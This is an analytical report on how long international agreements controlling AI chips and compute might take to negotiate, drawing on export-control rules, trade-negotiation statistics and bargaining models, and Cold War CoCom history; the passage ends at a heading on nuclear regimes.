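# How long international agreements to control AI chips and compute could take to negotiate

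## What would be negotiated, and when does the clock start and stop?

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Most of it comes from AI chips, processors built for the calculations that AI needs, which companies install by the thousand in data centres. Since 2022 the United States and some of its allies have restricted sales of advanced chips, or of the machines that make them, to China and other countries. Researchers have also proposed agreements that would cap the compute that any country, including the United States, may use for its most powerful AI systems. How long such agreements take to negotiate depends on what they cover, who has to sign, and which dates are counted as the start and end.

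### Why governments aim at compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard case for controlling AI through its hardware. Developers need data, algorithms and compute. Data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy and share, so governments have difficulty restricting access to them. Chips are physical objects that sellers can refuse to ship, and engineers can measure their performance. Large clusters of chips are detectable because they need big buildings and a lot of electricity. A few companies control the main steps of chip production.

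Those companies are based in a few countries. Nvidia, an American firm, designs most AI chips but does not make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the processors using extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. Only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines. TSMC then packages each processor with high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the processor in use. According to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), Nvidia's annual report lists TSMC and Samsung as its foundries (factories that make chips to other firms' designs) and the three big memory makers as its suppliers.

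Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compiled the market shares at each step as of July 2026:

| Step | Leading supplier | Share | Home country |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chip design | Nvidia | about 86% | United States |
| Fabrication of the most advanced processors | mainly TSMC | 92% in Taiwan | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | essentially all | South Korea, United States |
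| Advanced packaging | TSMC | about 90% | Taiwan |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | 100% | Netherlands |

Some of these figures are analysts' estimates, and the Taiwan figure comes from 2021 research, so it may have changed. TSMC's overall position has not weakened, though. In the second quarter of 2026 it held a record 72.5% of the world market for contract chipmaking, counting both old and new types of chip (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026).

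Outsiders can also count the chips fairly well. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Outsiders know less about where the chips are. The large data centres that Epoch AI identified from public sources held only 15 percent of the total. A government with inspectors and intelligence services could presumably do better.

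Friendly governments do not hold every chokepoint, and the concentration of those they do hold may not last. China produces about 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, a metal that chipmakers need, so it can retaliate against chip controls. Akimitsu recounts how it put gallium exports under licence in 2023 and banned them to the United States in 2024. Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found conflicting assessments of China's progress in chipmaking. Some place it generations behind in EUV lithography, while others describe Chinese chips as close to recent Western designs. They conclude that hardware controls have a limited window in which to work. Negotiators would therefore have a deadline, but its date is unknown.

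### How an export control works

An export control is a law that forbids sending listed goods, software or know-how abroad without a government licence. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules for chips. BIS keeps a control list of items that need a licence. It usually defines them by a performance threshold, because a list of product names would be out of date within months. For AI chips the main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the trillions of operations a chip can perform each second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on.

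Companies design around thresholds, so officials have to revise them. In October 2023 BIS added a limit on performance density, which relates a chip's performance to its size. According to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023), the aim was to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips to match the performance of restricted ones.

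Putting an item on a control list means only that the exporter must apply for permission to export it. Officials then weigh the destination, the end user (whoever will actually operate the chips) and the purpose. They may start from a presumption of denial, under which an application normally fails, or judge each case on its merits. On 15 January 2026 BIS moved exports of chips in the class of Nvidia's H200 to buyers in China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The rule in the Federal Register (2026) covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Its conditions include a limit on shipments of a product to China and Macau, which may not exceed half of what American customers have received, and testing by an independent laboratory in the United States before the chips leave. The rule changed China's access to chips a good deal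 without changing the performance thresholds on the control list. An agreement on a common list may therefore settle less than it seems to, unless it also covers how to treat applications.

A licence requirement can also depend on who uses the computing power after the chips are exported. Since 19 November 2026, the effective date given in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), US rules have covered chips in foreign data centres that rent out their capacity. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million TPP. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that listed chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than that amount to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. About 570 chips at the January rule's ceiling would reach the threshold, which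 is a small installation by current standards.

US export controls, unlike most national controls, apply beyond the country's borders. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing*, they cover goods of US origin, anything shipped from the United States, and foreign goods that contain more than a set share of US content, generally 25 percent. Under the foreign direct product rule, they also cover some goods made abroad with US technology.

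BIS's *Section 734.9 Foreign "Direct Product" Rules* (2024) sets out the elements of that rule: the US technology or software behind the product or the plant that made it, the type of product, and where it is going or what the seller knows about the transaction. For example, if a factory in Taiwan uses American tools to make a listed AI chip for the Singapore subsidiary of a company based in China, the sale needs an American licence even though the chip never enters the United States. This is because, since 2023, the rule for AI chips has depended on where the buyer's parent company has its headquarters. In December 2024, BIS created further rules of this type for chipmaking equipment and added controls on high-bandwidth memory.

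The foreign direct product rule affects the pace of any negotiation among allies because it lets Washington restrict a foreign company's sales first and bargain with its government afterwards, or signal that it could. This gives allied governments a reason to settle, since controls they write themselves are easier to live with than controls written in Washington, but also a reason to resent the process. The December 2024 rules contained exemptions for companies from some allied countries, and such exemptions are an obvious thing to bargain over.

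### Supplier agreements and mutual-limits agreements

Two quite different bargains go by the name of an agreement to control compute.

A supplier agreement is a deal among countries that make chips or chipmaking equipment to restrict sales to outsiders, whose consent is not needed. Going by the production chain, the necessary parties are the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, whose companies make many of the machines and materials that chip factories use. A December 2024 article from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, described a club that some US national security officials and analysts favour: the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, probably with Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom control no chokepoint in chip production, and Taiwan is not among the examples.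 This suggests that choosing members by political trust can produce a very different list from choosing them by industrial importance.

The members of a supplier agreement have to settle which items to list, at what thresholds and for which destinations, and whether to deny export licenses by default. Each member then enforces the result through its own law. Much of the difficulty is commercial, because countries whose companies sell heavily to China give up more than others, and every member worries that another's firms will take the business its own firms turn down.

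A mutual-limits agreement is a deal among rivals, including the United States and China, to limit their own use of compute. Washington and Beijing would both have to sign, and the chip-producing countries would probably have to join or at least cooperate, since they know where new chips go. Most proposals begin with a compute threshold, a number of calculations used in training an AI system above which special rules apply. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the proposals and finds starting thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range, so the proposals differ greatly in how many developers they would affect. Some add higher thresholds above which only a joint international laboratory could do the work, or nobody could. The parties would also have to agree on how to lower the thresholds as better algorithms get more out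 of the same compute, and how often to review them. Suggested intervals range from every couple of months to once a year.

Koopmanschap and Barten identify three components of international AI agreements: the rules, an institution to enforce them and settle disputes, and the technical means of checking and enforcing compliance. Of the eight proposals they compared, seven include on-site inspectors and seven include a registry of where chips are, but only three include export controls on AI chips and two include export controls on chipmaking equipment. A mutual-limits agreement along these lines would require more trust than a supplier agreement, because a government would have to accept foreign inspectors in its data centres, some of which may do military work, whereas a supplier agreement limits only its companies' sales.

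The two kinds of agreement can overlap, since a supplier agreement could become the part of a mutual-limits agreement that keeps new chips from countries that refuse to join. But they are likely to take different amounts of time to negotiate, so an average over both would not describe either one.

### How formal the agreement is

Agreements also vary in legal weight. Political commitments are the lightest because they are not legally binding. An example is the code of conduct for AI developers that the G7 countries issued in 2023 under their Hiroshima Process. Export-control regimes fall in the middle. They are standing groups of states that agree on a common control list and guidelines, which each state enforces through its own law. Treaties bind their members under international law and usually require ratification at home, which in the United States takes the votes of two-thirds of the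 senators present. Some treaties, such as the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, are framework conventions, which state general aims and leave the detail for later.

An agreement's legal weight doesn't determine its practical effect. A political commitment can stop a shipment within weeks if every member writes it into its export rules, while a binding treaty of broad principles may not stop any. Less formal agreements are quicker to reach but also quicker to undo. The H200 rule took effect the day it was published, and US law did not require BIS to consult the public first. Partners know that a government that can tighten its controls that quickly can loosen them just as quickly. Suppliers who broadly trust each other may accept this. Rivals probably need a more formal agreement, though they too sometimes settle for political commitments.

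### Three clocks

Claims about how quickly an agreement came together often use different finishing lines, and it helps to keep three of them apart.

- **Time to deal** runs from the opening of talks to an agreed text or an announced agreement in principle.
- **Time to force** runs from the opening of talks to binding rules in the members' laws.
- **Time to working controls** runs from the opening of talks to controls that governments enforce and, where they promised it, verify. Verification means the ways in which members check that others are keeping the agreement.

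The announcement of a deal normally has a date that everyone accepts. Entry into force is less clear. BIS released its November 2026 rule on the 16th and it took effect on the 19th, but data centres already serving the restricted customers got 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. If several countries are involved, an analyst also has to decide whether to wait for the slowest. No official date marks when controls start working, so the analyst has to judge when customs officers are catching enough and inspectors are seeing enough. That point is likely to come late for a mutual-limits agreement because, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), it is often necessary to find out where the chips are before checking what they are doing.

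In a hypothetical example, three countries that make chipmaking equipment hold their first formal session on 1 March 2030 and announce an agreement in principle on 1 July. The last of them amends its export law on 1 March 2031. Smuggling through a fourth country continues until 1 March 2033, when the three finish pooling their licensing records and inspecting the main resellers. The agreement took four months if the clock stops at the announcement, one year if it stops at the last change in law, and three years if it stops when the smuggling ends.

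### When talks begin

The starting point is open to dispute as well. In the same invented case, a newspaper revealed on 1 September 2029 that restricted machines had reached a weapons laboratory, and one of the three governments circulated a proposal on 1 December. The figures then look like this, in months:

| Count from | To the deal | To force | To working controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggering event | 10 | 18 | 42 |
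| First proposal | 7 | 15 | 39 |
| First formal session | 4 | 12 | 36 |

Starting the clock at the triggering event shows how long the world waited after the problem became plain, which matters to anyone worried about a fast-moving danger. But people disagree about which event was the trigger, and they usually choose it in hindsight. The US chip controls of October 2022, for example, could count as the trigger for the allied talks on chipmaking equipment or as one more move in a longer American campaign.

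Proposals are easier to date, but they take little effort to make. In 2023, two researchers published a plan for a treaty with a global compute cap. Counting from then gives three years so far, even if no government was paying attention.

The first formal session is the most definite of the three starting dates and best fits the phrase "opening of talks". It can also make talks look faster than they were, because negotiators often do the hardest bargaining in private and convene a session once they can expect it to succeed. Talks on export controls are often confidential, so the best publicly available date may be that of the first meeting a journalist heard about. In the invented case, choosing an earlier start adds at most six months. That more than doubles the time to a deal but adds only a sixth to the time to working controls, so the starting date matters most when assessing claims that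 an agreement came together quickly.

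## How long do international negotiations usually take, and what slows them?

The best statistics on how long governments take to reach agreements come from trade talks, because there have been hundreds of them and newspapers usually report when they start and end. Successful talks have taken two to three years on average, though a few took only months and one took seven and a half years. Security talks are fewer and more secretive, so most findings about what slows negotiations also come from trade. Probably only some of those findings apply to AI chips.

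### Average lengths in trade

In *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, Moser and Rose (2012) studied 88 regional trade agreements from 1988 to 2009. Using newswire and newspaper reports, they found that an average of 28 months passed between governments announcing that they would open talks and announcing a deal. This period starts slightly before the first formal session and excludes ratification. It also excludes the time between deal and signature, often weeks or months, when lawyers turned the political bargain into legal text.

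Agreements between rich and developing countries have taken somewhat longer. Baccini (2014), in *Cheap Talk*, looked at those that the United States, the European Union, Japan and a few other rich partners negotiated after 1990, and found that they took three years or more on average in almost every region. The agreement between the United States and Chile took three years, which he considers quick for a 989-page deal.

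Global trade talks have become much slower over time. They began under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), whose members met in long sessions called rounds, and moved to its successor, the World Trade Organization (WTO). Moser and Rose list the eight completed rounds:

| Round | Dates | Participants | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva | 1947 | 23 | 6 |
| Annecy | 1949 | 13 | 4 |
| Torquay | 1950–51 | 38 | 7 |
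| Geneva II | 1955–56 | 26 | 16 |
| Dillon | 1960–62 | 26 | 22 |
| Kennedy | 1964–67 | 62 | 37 |
| Tokyo | 1973–79 | 102 | 74 |
| Uruguay | 1986–94 | 123 | 91 |

Moser and Rose take the list as evidence that more participants mean longer talks. This is broadly right, but there are exceptions. Torquay had 38 participants and finished in 7 months, while Geneva II had 26 and took 16. Later rounds also covered harder subjects, such as farm subsidies in the Uruguay Round, and eight cases are too few to separate the effect of participant numbers from that of the agenda. In the first round, 23 participants cut 45,000 tariffs in six months, so a long technical list would not necessarily make chip-control talks long if the parties agreed on its purpose.

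### Failed talks are missing from the averages

Moser and Rose counted only agreements that governments had signed and reported to the WTO, so their sample leaves out talks that collapsed or stalled. Most other studies of treaties have the same flaw, which makes their averages too short as a guide for a government about to start negotiating.

Leaving out one unfinished negotiation can make the average length look much shorter. The eight completed GATT rounds took an average of 32 months. The ninth, the Doha Round, opened in November 2001 and had still not led to a comprehensive agreement by March 2020, according to *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2020). Including the 220 months it had lasted by then raises the average to 53 months, which is a minimum because the round had not finished.

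The sampling window also shortens the averages, because it leaves out talks that succeeded after it closed. In a sample that ends in 2009, for example, talks that opened in 2007 appear only if they finished within about two years.

Baccini's sample is unusual because it includes talks without a result. Of 84 negotiations, 14 had not produced a signed agreement by 2007. Some of those may have needed more time, but others broke down. The United States, for example, suspended talks with Ecuador in 2006 after Ecuador annulled an American oil company's contract. Baccini also found that about 40 percent of trade agreements signed after 2000 lacked usable negotiation dates, and that about 90 percent of these gaps involved small, poor countries, so he studied only deals with rich partners. Even the statistics on successful talks therefore mostly describe governments that attract press coverage.

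The one-in-six failure rate comes from talks between countries that wanted to trade with each other, and the rate is presumably higher for rivals negotiating about military power. Using 28 months as a starting point for a chip agreement assumes that the talks succeed, so forecasts based on historical averages also need a separate estimate of the chance of failure.

### Does evidence from trade apply to security?

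Until the 2000s, researchers had almost no data on negotiations outside trade. *International Multilateral Agreement Negotiations* (Gilligan and Simonelli, 2006) presents a dataset of 170 multilateral agreements on several subjects, recording how long each took to negotiate, how many states took part and who made the first proposal.

Simonelli (2011), in *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements*, analysed 168 agreements and found that when an intergovernmental organisation made the first proposal, talks on security took longer, while talks on other subjects took less time. Any explanation is a guess. An organisation's staff can save time by supplying a neutral draft on, say, customs forms, but governments may distrust a draft on weapons that they did not write themselves. Organisations may also tend to step in on security when the major powers are already stuck, in which case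 the proposal is not what slows the talks.

A factor that speeds up trade talks may slow down security talks, so each finding from trade needs to be checked separately for security. If the pattern held for compute, an agreement on mutual limits that began as a United Nations draft would take longer to negotiate than one that began as a joint text from the United States and China.

### The number of parties

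To measure what lengthens talks, Moser and Rose used a hazard model, a method that medical researchers use to study survival times. The hazard is the chance that talks still under way will conclude at a given moment, for example this month. The model starts from a baseline hazard, which can rise or fall as the talks go on, and multiplies it by a factor for each feature of the negotiation:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

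Here h₀(t) is the baseline, each x is a feature, and each β is that feature's weight, estimated from the data. A feature with a negative β lowers, at every moment, the chance that talks conclude, so they last longer.

The coefficient on the logarithm of the number of parties is −0.642. Going from 2 parties to 10 therefore multiplies the hazard (the chance of concluding in any given month) by 5^−0.642, or about 0.36. If the countries come from more than one region of the world, a coefficient of −0.687 multiplies the hazard by about 0.50. Together, these effects make ten countries from several regions about 0.18 times as likely to conclude in any given month as two countries from the same region.

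This does not mean that the talks take exactly five or six times as long, because the baseline changes over time. Under the model, when half of the talks between two neighbours have concluded, 78 percent of ten-party talks in a single region would still be going on, as would 88 percent of ten-party talks across regions. These estimates are rough. Based on the standard errors, the factor of 0.36 lies somewhere between 0.24 and 0.54.

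Richer countries and countries more open to trade concluded negotiations sooner, but these effects were weaker. Population size, the volume of trade among the members, and US or EU participation made no clear difference.

*The Duration of Multilateral Negotiations in the Council of the European Union* (Häge, 2012) used a computer simulation to explore why the number of parties affects how long talks take. It placed between 6 and 30 negotiators on a grid that represented their policy preferences. In each round, a negotiator could move to the position of the nearest group if that group was at least as large as its own. The negotiators wanted to belong to a group big enough to block a decision, because others would then have to take their views into account. Each move carried a penalty, and more impatient negotiators moved more readily. The length of the talks rose almost in a straight line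 with the number of negotiators, because a blocking group needs more members in a larger body and takes longer to form. Impatience shortened the talks a great deal. The initial distance between negotiators' preferences made little difference, which is surprising because studies of real EU decisions agree that diverging preferences cause delay.

The effect of adding parties probably carries over to a supplier agreement, since every extra government brings its own companies and agencies whatever the subject. By Moser and Rose's estimate, expanding a group of three (say the United States, Japan and the Netherlands) to five by adding Taiwan and South Korea would cut the monthly chance of concluding by about 28 percent. That would slow the talks but not rule out an agreement. The number of parties is a poor guide to how long a mutual-limits agreement would take. Talks between only the United States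 and China would have the fewest possible parties, but the two countries are in different regions, which in trade talks roughly halves the chance of concluding at any moment. Few pairs of countries in a trade sample also regard each other as military threats.

### The decision rule

Häge's simulation assumes that a large majority can outvote the rest. He notes that it does not apply to talks that need unanimity, where each state can block a decision by itself and has no reason to build a coalition. He also reports that studies of real EU decisions consistently show that allowing majority votes shortens the process.

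Miettinen and Vanberg modelled the difference. In each round of their game, every party can publicly commit to rejecting any offer below some minimum. These commitments sometimes collapse, as a minister's red line does when domestic support fades. One party, chosen at random, then proposes how to divide the gains. Under unanimity, the parties often make demands that cannot all be met, and they cannot agree until enough commitments collapse in the same round.

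The delay can grow quickly with the number of parties. If each commitment has an even chance of collapsing in a given round, and everyone except the proposer must back down in the same round, three parties need 4 rounds on average and five need 16. With quarterly meetings, that is one year for three parties and four years for five. In the model, longer gaps between sessions can also increase the losses from requiring unanimity.

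The delay disappears if the rule requires the consent of all parties but one. The others can then leave out a party that demands too much, so nobody gains by making extreme demands. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon, 1998) describes the same pressure in real talks. When Britain held up negotiations on Europe's single market in the 1980s, France and Germany signaled that they might form their own free-trade area.

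These results apply to existing export-control regimes that work by consensus, such as the Wassenaar Arrangement. But a better voting rule would not help much with chips, because the threat of exclusion works only on countries the others can do without. If the other suppliers outvoted the Netherlands and the Dutch government kept licensing ASML's machines, the controls would have a large gap. The Netherlands or Taiwan could therefore hold up a supplier agreement under any voting rule, though Australia or Canada could hardly do so. The United States and China would each have a veto over a mutual-limits agreement for the same reason.

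### How long the agreement is meant to last

Fearon argued that when governments expect to deal with each other for a long time, agreements become easier to enforce but harder to reach. Political scientists used to argue that this expectation, which they called the shadow of the future, makes cooperation easier because a government that cheats today will face consequences later.

His model has two phases. In the first, two states choose between two deals. Both prefer either deal to none, but they disagree about which is better. Each holds out for its preferred deal, and both are worse off without an agreement until one gives in. In the second phase, they live under the chosen deal, and either could gain by cheating until the other notices. A government that cares about the distant future is less tempted to cheat. But it also holds out longer, because it loses less by waiting and has more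 to gain from years under the deal it prefers.

If neither side gives in at once, the expected wait is

g ÷ [r × (1 + c₁ + c₂ − g)]

where g is the gap between the two deals, c₁ and c₂ are what each state loses per year without an agreement, and r is the yearly rate at which governments discount the future. In Fearon's example, g is 1, both costs are 5 and r is 10 percent. The expected wait is 1 ÷ (0.1 × 10), or one year, and the chance of settling within a year is about 63 percent. If the governments are more patient and r is 5 percent, the wait doubles to two years and the chance of settling in the first year falls to 39 percent. If r stays at 10 percent but the cost of having no deal doubles for both sides, the wait falls to six months.

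The model's weak point is that it allows only two deals. Real negotiators can compromise between them, and in models where negotiators can do so freely and know each other's interests, they usually agree at once. Fearon concedes that theory gives no clear answer for the realistic case, where each side is unsure how badly the other needs a deal. In some models of that case, states again delay agreement, because holding out proves that they can manage without one.

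In a random sample of agreements on different subjects, Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff (2015), in *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?*, found that those with an end date, or otherwise meant to be short-lived, took half as long to negotiate as the rest. Negotiators may include end dates more often on easy subjects, so the end date itself may account for only part of the difference. The finding probably applies to security agreements better than the trade results do, because the sample was not limited to trade.

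Negotiators on compute might do better to start with a short-term, renewable agreement, because neither side would be fighting over terms that last for decades. The parties would have to revise its thresholds often anyway as algorithms improve. But a government might be unwilling to admit foreign inspectors to its data centres or give up chip sales for a deal that could lapse in two years.

Fearon's account of the early Cold War suggests that governments also delay agreements when they expect their bargaining position to improve. In 1955 John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state, argued that the Soviet economy could not match American arms production indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up its bargaining power for little in return. He thought the arms race was expensive but expected the Soviet Union to give in first. Officials in Washington who believe that chip controls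 will widen the American lead have a similar reason to wait, and so do officials in Beijing who expect Chinese chipmakers to catch up. The two forecasts can't both be right, but as long as each group believes its own, neither has much reason to make concessions.

The model also explains why some talks never begin. Governments have no reason to bargain seriously if they expect to be unable to detect cheating. Fearon points out that American and Soviet arms talks in the 1950s were mostly for show, at a time when Moscow refused inspections on its territory. The 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere succeeded in an area where each side could observe the other's activity for itself, and serious talks on missile numbers followed once satellites could count missiles. Poor monitoring was not the only obstacle in the 1950s, because many American officials preferred an arms build-up to any deal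 they could imagine. Still, because poor monitoring can keep serious talks from starting, samples of negotiations leave out many of the hardest problems. Agreeing on mutual limits on compute may be one of them until inspectors have a reliable way to check compliance.

### Depth and approval at home

Talks take longer when an agreement requires governments to change more. *On the Path to Trade Liberalisation* (Mölders 2015) found that trade agreements with more provisions beyond the WTO's own rules took longer to negotiate and to ratify. *Seal the Deal?* (Lechner and Wüthrich 2016) compared the planned agreements in 198 trade negotiations with those their members had already signed. It found that democratic governments became reluctant when a new agreement went far beyond their earlier ones. Services, investment and intellectual property, which reach further into a country's own laws than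 tariffs do, were among the most difficult subjects for them.

The comparison with earlier agreements is probably the most useful part for chips. Governments that already share control lists would be adding items to a familiar kind of commitment. But the United States and China have no earlier agreement on compute to build on, and inspections of data centres would intrude on domestic affairs at least as much as rules on foreign investment do.

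The evidence on domestic approval is less consistent. Mölders found that less democratic countries negotiate for longer, but in an earlier working paper, Mölders linked democracy and strong political constraints to delay, mainly at ratification. That paper also found that negotiation and ratification both took longer when the European Union took part, whereas Moser and Rose had found no clear effect of EU participation. Wüthrich (2020), in *Seeking Domestic Approval*, studied how long 270 trade agreements waited for ratification and found that neither the depth of the agreement nor the number of domestic players with a veto affected the wait. The safest conclusion is that domestic approval affects timing in particular cases, but nobody can reliably say by how many months.

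Baccini found more clearly that countries with less corruption and a stronger rule of law finished their trade talks sooner. He attributes this to their partners being able to tell more easily what they wanted and what they would do. This favours the supplier countries, which know each other's legal systems well, but it is a bad sign for talks between two governments that keep their AI programmes partly secret from each other.

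An approaching election can make an agreement easier or harder to reach. *Reelection and Renegotiation* (2018), a theoretical paper, models a government that negotiates with a foreign partner before an election and may lose power afterwards. In the model, an approaching election helps if the government is friendly to the project, because the foreign partner is willing to offer generous terms to encourage voters to reelect the government. It makes agreement harder if the government is hostile, because a generous deal would make voters want a friendlier government to preserve the deal, which gives the hostile one less reason to sign.

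The evidence on ratification matters mainly for a treaty, which the US Senate would normally have to approve. Members of a supplier agreement can usually put it into effect through their export rules. The argument about elections applies to both kinds of agreement, because a new president can loosen export rules without the Senate's approval.

### Deadlines

Lechner and Wüthrich note that bargainers in laboratory experiments reach agreement faster when they face a formal deadline. Diplomats often set their own deadlines, but Fearon found that these did little to extract final offers in the GATT rounds. The deadline that worked in the Kennedy Round came from outside the talks. The US Congress had given the president authority to negotiate until mid-1967, and the administration did not ask for an extension. Once the other governments saw that they would get no more time, they made the key concessions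 in the last days before the authority ran out.

The Uruguay Round missed deadlines of the same type. Talks on farm subsidies broke down in December 1990, just before the American negotiating authority expired. Congress extended the authority to June 1993, and that date also passed without a deal. Fearon suggests that the 1990 deadline was less believable because the law already provided for an extension. A deadline seems to speed up talks only if the negotiators cannot move it and all of them know that.

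This finding probably applies to security negotiations too, since negotiators there are also tempted to wait for the other side's last offer, but the evidence for it is limited to a few cases and some experiments. Chip talks have few firm deadlines, because governments can postpone a summit or extend an expiring rule. A supplier agreement would have a real deadline, the day Chinese firms can make what the suppliers refuse to sell, but nobody knows when that will be, so negotiators have no set date by which they must make a final offer.

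## How long did earlier export-control regimes take to build?

The talks that created export-control regimes are the closest precedents for a supplier agreement on compute. The founders usually produced a text within two years of opening talks, faster than the 28 months that Moser and Rose found for trade deals. Closing gaps in the controls took much longer. In the nuclear case, almost eighteen years passed between the first session and rules covering the parts that would-be bomb-makers were buying.

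### CoCom, 1948 to 1950

The United States and its allies used the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep strategic goods from the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. *The Consultative Group* (1955), a US Department of Commerce study that was secret at the time, dates the steps in its creation. The US government decided on 17 December 1947 to control its own exports to the bloc and began licensing them on 1 March 1948. On 26 March the Cabinet told officials to seek similar controls from Western Europe and Canada, and on 27 August American officials in Europe received instructions to open talks.

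American officials at first talked with each government separately. Early in 1949 Britain and France drew up a joint list that followed the American lists but was much shorter, and officials went over the differences in technical meetings that summer. By then officials had concluded that separate talks would not be enough. Six governments met informally in Paris in October 1949, and in November they decided to make the group permanent. In January 1950 the group agreed to set up CoCom as its working committee. CoCom first met in February, and the parent group approved the lists and basic principles in May.

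The CoCom deal took about 15 months from the August 1948 instructions, and agreed lists took about 20. In *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), a research agency of the US Congress, put the start of operations at 1 January 1950, which changes the timeline by only a few weeks. More importantly, OTA doubted that the members ever wrote their understanding down. They had no treaty and no legal duty to follow CoCom's decisions, and each applied the lists through its own licensing.

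Working controls came later. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* summarises a February 1951 conference at which American envoys in Eastern Europe were still asking for better ways to prevent leaks. CoCom's members later added certificates showing that goods had arrived in the country that ordered them, and permits for goods passing through a member's territory. They also agreed to regulate deals that their citizens arranged for goods located abroad. The United States had that last control in place from June 1953, but Britain did not adopt it until January 1955, more than six years after the talks began.

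Members kept renegotiating what the controls covered after the founding deal. According to an estimate that OTA reproduced, the embargo list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War. After the fighting stopped, European governments pressed for more trade, and members cut the list to 170 items in August 1954 and to 118 by July 1958. The commerce department complained in 1955 of "interminably long and difficult negotiations" over remaining items such as ships and metal-rolling mills. Members could agree on a first list quickly partly because they knew they could reopen it.

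### Cold War controls on computers

Computers were some of CoCom's hardest cases because a machine that runs a company's accounts can also help design a weapon. AI chips are hard to control now for the same reason. Members argued about the industrial list, which covered dual-use goods (civilian goods with military uses), but rarely about the munitions and nuclear lists. They embargoed the most sensitive dual-use goods, capped the quantity of others, and let firms sell the rest if the exporting government monitored where they went. Computers and related technology were among the most frequent entries under embargo.

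A firm could still sell embargoed goods if its government requested a one-time exception and the members' representatives, who met weekly in Paris, approved it unanimously. The value of approved exceptions for computers rose from $21 million in 1971 to $168 million in 1977, when computers accounted for well over half of the total. In 1977, CoCom turned down 31 of the 1,087 requests for all goods. The United States objected in 30 of those 31 cases, yet American exporters had filed 419 of all the requests, because they led the world in computers and were sometimes the only suppliers. CoCom refused only about 3 percent of requests, so the embargo worked more like a screening system than a ban, though some firms presumably did not apply because they expected a refusal.

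CoCom's screening was slow. Its procedure called for an answer within 18 days, but according to OTA, a presidential task force found that seeking CoCom's approval added an average of 40 days to most American export cases. Congressional auditors examined 76 requests that other members had submitted to Washington in 1977. They found that the United States, the strictest member, delayed more cases than any other member, and for longer, and that some of its export officials did not know the deadlines existed.

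Members also suspected each other of using the process to win business. In July 1978 President Carter refused to let the American company Sperry-Univac sell a computer to the Soviet news agency TASS. The contract eventually went to a French firm, and Carter reversed his decision in April 1979. West German officials cited the episode to OTA with some bewilderment. French officials complained that governments objected to an ally's sale only until their own companies could make the same product. Similar suspicions are likely in any agreement on chips, since governments would be ruling on sales by their own companies' competitors.

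Thresholds went out of date between reviews. Members overhauled the lists in 1954, 1958, 1961, 1964, 1967, 1971 and 1974–75, and were doing so again in 1979, so an entry typically stood for three or four years. If the fastest computers doubled in speed every two years, a threshold set at half the speed of the best machine would be an eighth of the best speed four years later, and would cover a lot of ordinary equipment. OTA noted that the American arrangements for preparing a review tended to disappear once the review was over, which delayed the next one.

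American and Japanese companies built nearly all the world's supercomputers, so the two governments had a separate arrangement for these machines alongside CoCom and did not need anyone else's consent. They used a common performance threshold and required safeguards at the buyer's site, such as limits on who could use the machine and records of what they ran on it. Because it needed only two governments, the arrangement is the nearest Cold War equivalent of a supplier agreement on AI chips.

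The US government repeatedly raised the performance threshold above which it controlled computer exports. In the early 1990s the threshold was 195 million theoretical operations per second (Mtops), a measure similar to the total processing performance that BIS uses for AI chips. It rose to 1,500 Mtops in 1994. For civilian buyers in countries such as Russia and China, the limit was 7,000 Mtops from January 1996 and 190,000 by early 2002, which means it doubled about every 15 months. Policy had relaxed after the Cold War, but the threshold rose mainly because chipmakers were selling ever faster processors by the million and buyers could link ordinary machines together, so an old threshold soon covered equipment that anyone could get. In 2006 the US government replaced the Mtops measure.

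At that pace, a threshold that took 15 months to negotiate would be out of date by a factor of two on the day it was agreed. Compute negotiators would therefore do better to agree on a way of adjusting the threshold than on a figure alone. A threshold for AI chips may last longer than one for supercomputers, because few companies make the chips and nobody can yet assemble an equivalent from parts on open sale. But BIS had to add its performance-density limit only a year after its first chip controls, so having few suppliers does not make a threshold durable.

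### The nuclear regimes

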